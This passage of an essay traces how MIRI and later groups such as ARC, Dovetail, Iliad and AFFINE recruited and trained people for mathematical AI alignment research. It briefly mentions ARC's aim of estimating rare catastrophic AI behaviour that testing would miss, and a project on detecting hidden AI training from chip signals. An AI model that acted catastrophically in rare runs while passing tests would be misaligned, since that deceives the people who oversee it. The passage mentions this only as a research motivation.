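Since about 2023, several other organisations have looked for people who can do mathematical research on alignment. We would expect them to have struggled as MIRI did if such people were rare everywhere, but to have found people MIRI would have missed if its taste was the obstacle. The comparison is rough, because many more people worried about AI in 2026 than in 2014, and few of these organisations want exactly the kind of research MIRI wanted.

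### The team leaves MIRI

MIRI reported in its January 2024 strategy update that its agent foundations team had stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and that by then it had stopped trying to expand the team. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI advanced they had grown more pessimistic about this kind of work yielding significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group with its own funds under MIRI's legal umbrella, but they decided to part ways.

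Neither a lack of money nor a lack of people was the reason. MIRI had just over two years of reserves, so it dropped a fundraiser planned for the end of 2024, which would have been its first since 2019. It was also letting go of researchers it had struggled to find. A footnote to the January update suggests how far its leaders' view of the problem had changed. Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. On that view, nobody alive is suited to the work, so recruiting could not solve the shortage.

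In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant. He asked readers to support him with monthly payments and expected to continue working on agent foundations, especially the question of when one intelligence can trust another. He also thought that MIRI's secrecy had significantly slowed its research by cutting off feedback, though he knew that some at MIRI disagreed.

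Readers discussed the team's future in the comments on MIRI's (2024) LessWrong newsletter. One of them was trying to help the team form a new organisation, but it had not settled on a leader or an agenda. AFFINE, the new Agent Foundations Field Network, applied for money for several former members and got only relatively small amounts. A member of MIRI's staff explained that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but personally thought the research did more good than harm. For a while, then, the field had experienced researchers without salaries, the opposite of the shortage MIRI used to describe. At least one researcher seems to have stayed at MIRI, since a third-party copy of its 2026 staff page still lists Sam Eisenstat under research.

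Far more money arrived in 2026. *Sequent* announced a nonprofit, since renamed Resolution, that would combine alignment theory with automated research. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of statistics called singular learning theory to alignment. One founder, Daniel Murfet, had earlier given up a tenured post to do this work. The founders aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, promised $108 million outright and made the other $52 million depend on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needed. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* reports that a group working on agent foundations had joined by early September.

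### Theorists with no record in alignment

Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), also in Berkeley, is probably the closest comparison to MIRI. In 2023 ARC invited people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science to apply to its theory team, even if they had never worked on alignment. At the time it was trying to design training methods that would make an AI system report its beliefs honestly.

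ARC's candidates took a three-hour take-home test of mathematical and computing puzzles, had a half-hour call and spent a day at the office. ARC aimed to decide within six weeks and to pay candidates for their time where it could. People without a research record could come as visiting researchers for one to three months, and ARC expected to invite about half of them to stay. Most salaries were between $150,000 and $400,000. The people who complained about MIRI's hiring in 2022 had asked for much of this.

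ARC's hiring process doesn't prove that theorists were plentiful. The "half" was a forecast that covered only people who had already passed the test. The team had three permanent members at the time, and it paused hiring in January 2024 but later resumed. In 2025 ARC was offering visiting posts all year round, and most of its team had joined that way. ARC also paid much better than MIRI usually did, so we can't tell how much of any hiring success came from the salary and how much from the kind of problem it offered.

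ARC said it was looking beyond alignment researchers because its work had reached the stage of concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A small example is finding the average output of a network with a single unit, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaging the outputs from 100 random inputs will typically miss the true value by about 0.06. Calculus gives the exact value, 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without trying any inputs.

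Real networks have many layers of such units, and the calculation soon becomes too hard to do exactly. ARC's researchers instead estimate how the numbers are distributed after the first layer, use that to estimate the distribution after the second, and continue through the last layer. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of its researchers, sets out the underlying conjecture that, for any type of network and any degree of precision, some method that reasons from the network's internal numbers does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks. ARC cares because an AI system might do something catastrophic once in a billion runs. A million tests would almost certainly miss it, so sampling would put the risk at zero, whereas a calculation might give an estimate above zero.

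A probability theorist can work on this without any opinion about AI risk, and ARC can check the answer by comparing its error and computing time with those of sampling. The researcher says the work is easy to divide among academics. One could extend the method to transformers, the networks behind chatbots, and another could try it on Turing machines. Muehlhauser's worry that such people will drift towards useless questions matters less for this work, because ARC still learns something from each new kind of network.

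Other parts of ARC's agenda look more like MIRI's. The work on real-world data currently requires too much background to hand to outsiders, though the researcher thinks ARC could separate out some suitable pieces. Another part, which ARC has barely started, concerns what an AI system should be aligned to. Productive work on it requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of the rest of the field, and the researcher knows few people who have both. So one employer can have many possible recruits for one problem and almost none for another, depending on how precisely each problem is stated.

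This is evidence against the idea that few people can do useful mathematics for alignment. It is weaker evidence that MIRI could have hired differently in 2014, because stating a problem precisely can be half the work, as Yudkowsky had said of the Löbian obstacle. ARC needed years of research by a few people before it could give problems to strangers.

### Newcomers to agent foundations

Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, comes closer to MIRI's subject. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes the group's first paid program, which its founder advertised in September 2024. Fourteen people applied, and the founder interviewed four and accepted three. He also took on someone from an earlier project. He was "blown away by the quality of applicants" and wished he had more money to give out. Some applicants were already in the LessWrong community, while others seemed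 to be applying for anything to do with AI.

He rejected some applicants because they knew too little mathematics, and others because they clearly had no particular interest in agent foundations. Some had research interests too far from his own, which sounds like MIRI's requirement of shared taste. But he also turned people away because they knew too much mathematics or were too far along in their careers for him to help. Counting only the people he accepted would give three suitable applicants, but at least a few of the others were unsuitable only because of who was running the program.

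We don't yet know how good the fellows were as researchers. Between them they worked about 1,000 hours, or roughly six full-time weeks each, at $25 an hour. They wrote four explanations of existing research and two posts with small original results, but no papers. The founder thought agent foundations takes longer than three months, and extended the fellowship by another four. He also partly blamed himself, since he had been doing research for three years without producing a result.

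Dovetail later received a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. For its next round, Dovetail (2025) sought roughly four to six people to work for ten weeks, with the possibility of staying for a year, and was open even to enthusiastic undergraduates. In the following round, funding conditions limited Dovetail (2026) to people living in the UK, which shrank its pool of candidates for a reason unrelated to ability.

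Iliad, which runs conferences and courses on mathematical alignment research, recruits on a larger scale. Its courses grew out of a six-week residency with PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence. PIBBSS (2025) hoped that the residents would start their own research groups. *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* (2026) describes a month of teaching and a three-month research fellowship, both in London. Iliad wanted people who might do a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but didn't require the degree. In its autumn announcement, Iliad said it would select people by their "estimated mathematical strength". This is close to Muehlhauser's 2012 plan to find mathematical ability first and teach the rest.

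Iliad (2026) added three more fellowship groups, starting in October, November and December, and cited the number and quality of its applicants as well as the urgency of the problem, but gave no figures. Iliad also teaches interpretability, learning theory and other subjects besides agent foundations, so some of those applicants may have had no interest in MIRI's questions. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes a conference on agent foundations alone, planned for around 35 people, the same number of researchers that MIRI's workshops had attracted in 2013.

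Public grants reached many more people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The fund totalled £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, a typical project gets between £50,000 and £1 million, and the fields include computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. In *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Brooks (2026) reports that four Canadian projects drew on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics.

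MIRI had wanted people to move to Berkeley and take up its agenda, whereas these applicants could propose work from their own discipline. Many scholars will evidently apply on those terms, but applying for a grant takes little commitment, most of these projects are not agent foundations, and it is too early to judge what they produce. Funding was not steady either, as UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the institute is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026.

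None of these programs provides an example of someone MIRI rejected who then did first-rate agent foundations research, which would be the best evidence that MIRI's hiring bar was wrong. They do show that by 2025 more able people were asking to learn this kind of work than there were places for. Some of that interest must be recent, since AI was in the news every day by then. MIRI's efforts also helped create it, and former MIRI researchers such as Demski now do some of the teaching.

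### Who would supervise them?

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs the training program that Viktoriya later joined, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They described plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the quality of guidance falls, even when there is money for more. Organisations therefore practise what Teichman calls "hyper-selectivity", hiring people who need almost no supervision and can set their own research direction.

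Teichman's interviewees trusted direct experience of working with somebody far more than interviews or publications, much as MIRI trusted its workshops. They found research taste the hardest skill to teach. Some thought even a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell an independent researcher from somebody who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so that they could see four or five times as many candidates.

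The study is limited because it summarises impressions, mostly of technical safety research in general, from interviews held a decade after MIRI's main search for mathematicians. MATS, which trains junior researchers, also has an interest in employers hiring more of them. Some larger organisations told Teichman that they had enough people to supervise newcomers but that internal headcount limits held them back, so a lack of supervisors is not the whole explanation even now.

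MIRI may also have been short of supervisors. Shlegeris thought so in the case of engineers, and Open Philanthropy's advisers believed that a supervised student would have produced more than MIRI's newer researchers did. Soares had disagreed in 2016. ARC's methods show how much time supervision can take. Members of its theory team worked alone most of the time but met an adviser often, for example twice a week. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, the page for a theory stream that ARC runs for trainees, promises at least one hour a week with a mentor and says that two or three are not uncommon. If each of MIRI's six researchers had given one newcomer three hours a week at the end of 2015, the total would have been 18 hours, less than half of one person's working week.

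Besides putting in the hours, a supervisor has to understand the subject well enough to notice when a student has gone wrong, and in 2014 perhaps half a dozen people understood MIRI's problems that well. Dovetail's founder let his four fellows choose four different projects and found that he could not keep up with them technically, even on projects he had suggested. He had also twice seen newcomers spend about three months getting up to speed.

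MIRI's shortage was therefore probably partly a shortage of supervisors, at least for people just below the bar. They might have become good researchers with a year of guidance, but MIRI mostly looked for people who didn't need it. The scarcity could still be real, because the missing supervisors would themselves have been agent foundations researchers. But each researcher MIRI trained could have helped train the next, so hiring only people who needed no help would have prolonged the shortage.

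AFFINE tried to work around the problem by holding a month-long seminar near Prague in spring 2026, with food and lodging covered. So many people applied that Bagiński and Roberts also opened it to remote participants (*Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*). The organisers' retrospective, *AFFINE* (2026), says there are not many truly good mentors. The thirty people who came to the seminar therefore taught one another, using an app where they could list topics they were willing to explain.

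The organisers found the participants impressively clever but hard to steer. They wanted people to think about the whole alignment problem without trying to produce anything, but the participants assumed that the organisers were secretly judging their output. According to one participant, the organisers called a compulsory meeting halfway through to tell everyone to stop. The participants later gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10, which shows that they enjoyed it, but not whether people can learn research taste from one another in a month. The organisers admitted that they had no way to measure their main goal.

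### How MIRI recruits now

MIRI has changed how it recruits since it moved to policy. Brewer and Barnett (2025), in *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship*, described an eight-week program for 2026. One of its main aims was to find full-time staff. The fellowship paid $1,200 a week. Fellows would spend the first week in Berkeley, with flights and housing covered, and could then work from anywhere. They would choose a project from a prepared list or design their own, with guidance from the team. The application took about an hour.

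The new program was much easier for somebody with a job or a family to enter than the unpaid route MIRI had recommended to research fellows in 2022. It still couldn't sponsor visas, and it was still meant for people who cared deeply about existential risk and could work alone for long stretches.

The subject made this easier. One suggested project is to find which signals from a computer chip best reveal that somebody is using it to train an AI system, even if they are trying to hide it. Another is to work out what legal powers an American president has to halt AI development. An engineer or a lawyer can start on these in the first week, and others in the same profession can judge the answer. MIRI could not have written such a list for all of agent foundations, but it had a few suitable problems, and it could have offered the 2016 type theory project in much the same way.

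### What remains scarce when AI can prove theorems

AI systems can now prove major theorems, which changes the value of the mathematical skill that MIRI once looked for. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong post from the summer of 2026, a mathematician describes colleagues watching amateurs use a chatbot to produce career-making proofs. Senior researchers were leaving for the leading AI companies, many without having spent even five minutes thinking about the risk of extinction. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, had gone to OpenAI to work on safety.

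Mathematicians of the calibre that Yudkowsky's advisers had thought wouldn't change fields for money were now changing fields. But they were doing so while AI was upending their own profession, so their moves are weak evidence about whether MIRI could have hired such people in 2022.

A reader recalled that MIRI had once tried to divide the alignment problem into parts that mathematicians would enjoy, and asked which parts still mattered. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked at MIRI, doubted that anyone could "feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter". In his experience, people didn't seem inclined to stay with a hard question for years and keep making progress on it. He wasn't sure why, and said he might be deluded. His own history is a partial counterexample, since a MIRI summer program persuaded him in 2015 that he could start working on the problem immediately.

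Another commenter blamed the problems, which seemed either badly defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. One example was the question, familiar from the prisoner's dilemma between copies, of what would follow if something logically impossible were true. No such situation exists, so a researcher first has to make a philosophical decision about which properties a good answer should have. Once someone has listed those properties, an AI system may well be able to prove whether a given definition has them.

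AFFINE's organisers make the same distinction. They expect AI to keep improving fastest at well-specified problems, where a computer can check the answer, and they think the decisive human skill will be finding the right questions and stating them clearly. They quote Demski, who said that Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him, so that he could just keep making progress. He was describing his own work, in which he already knew what to ask.

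Teichman heard something similar from employers, who expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also thought that people who create new research directions would become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well the forecasts in MATS's 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that he had not formally checked. AFFINE's organisers run seminars in the skill they expect to be scarce. Neither group tested whether AI systems are worse than people at choosing questions in agent foundations.
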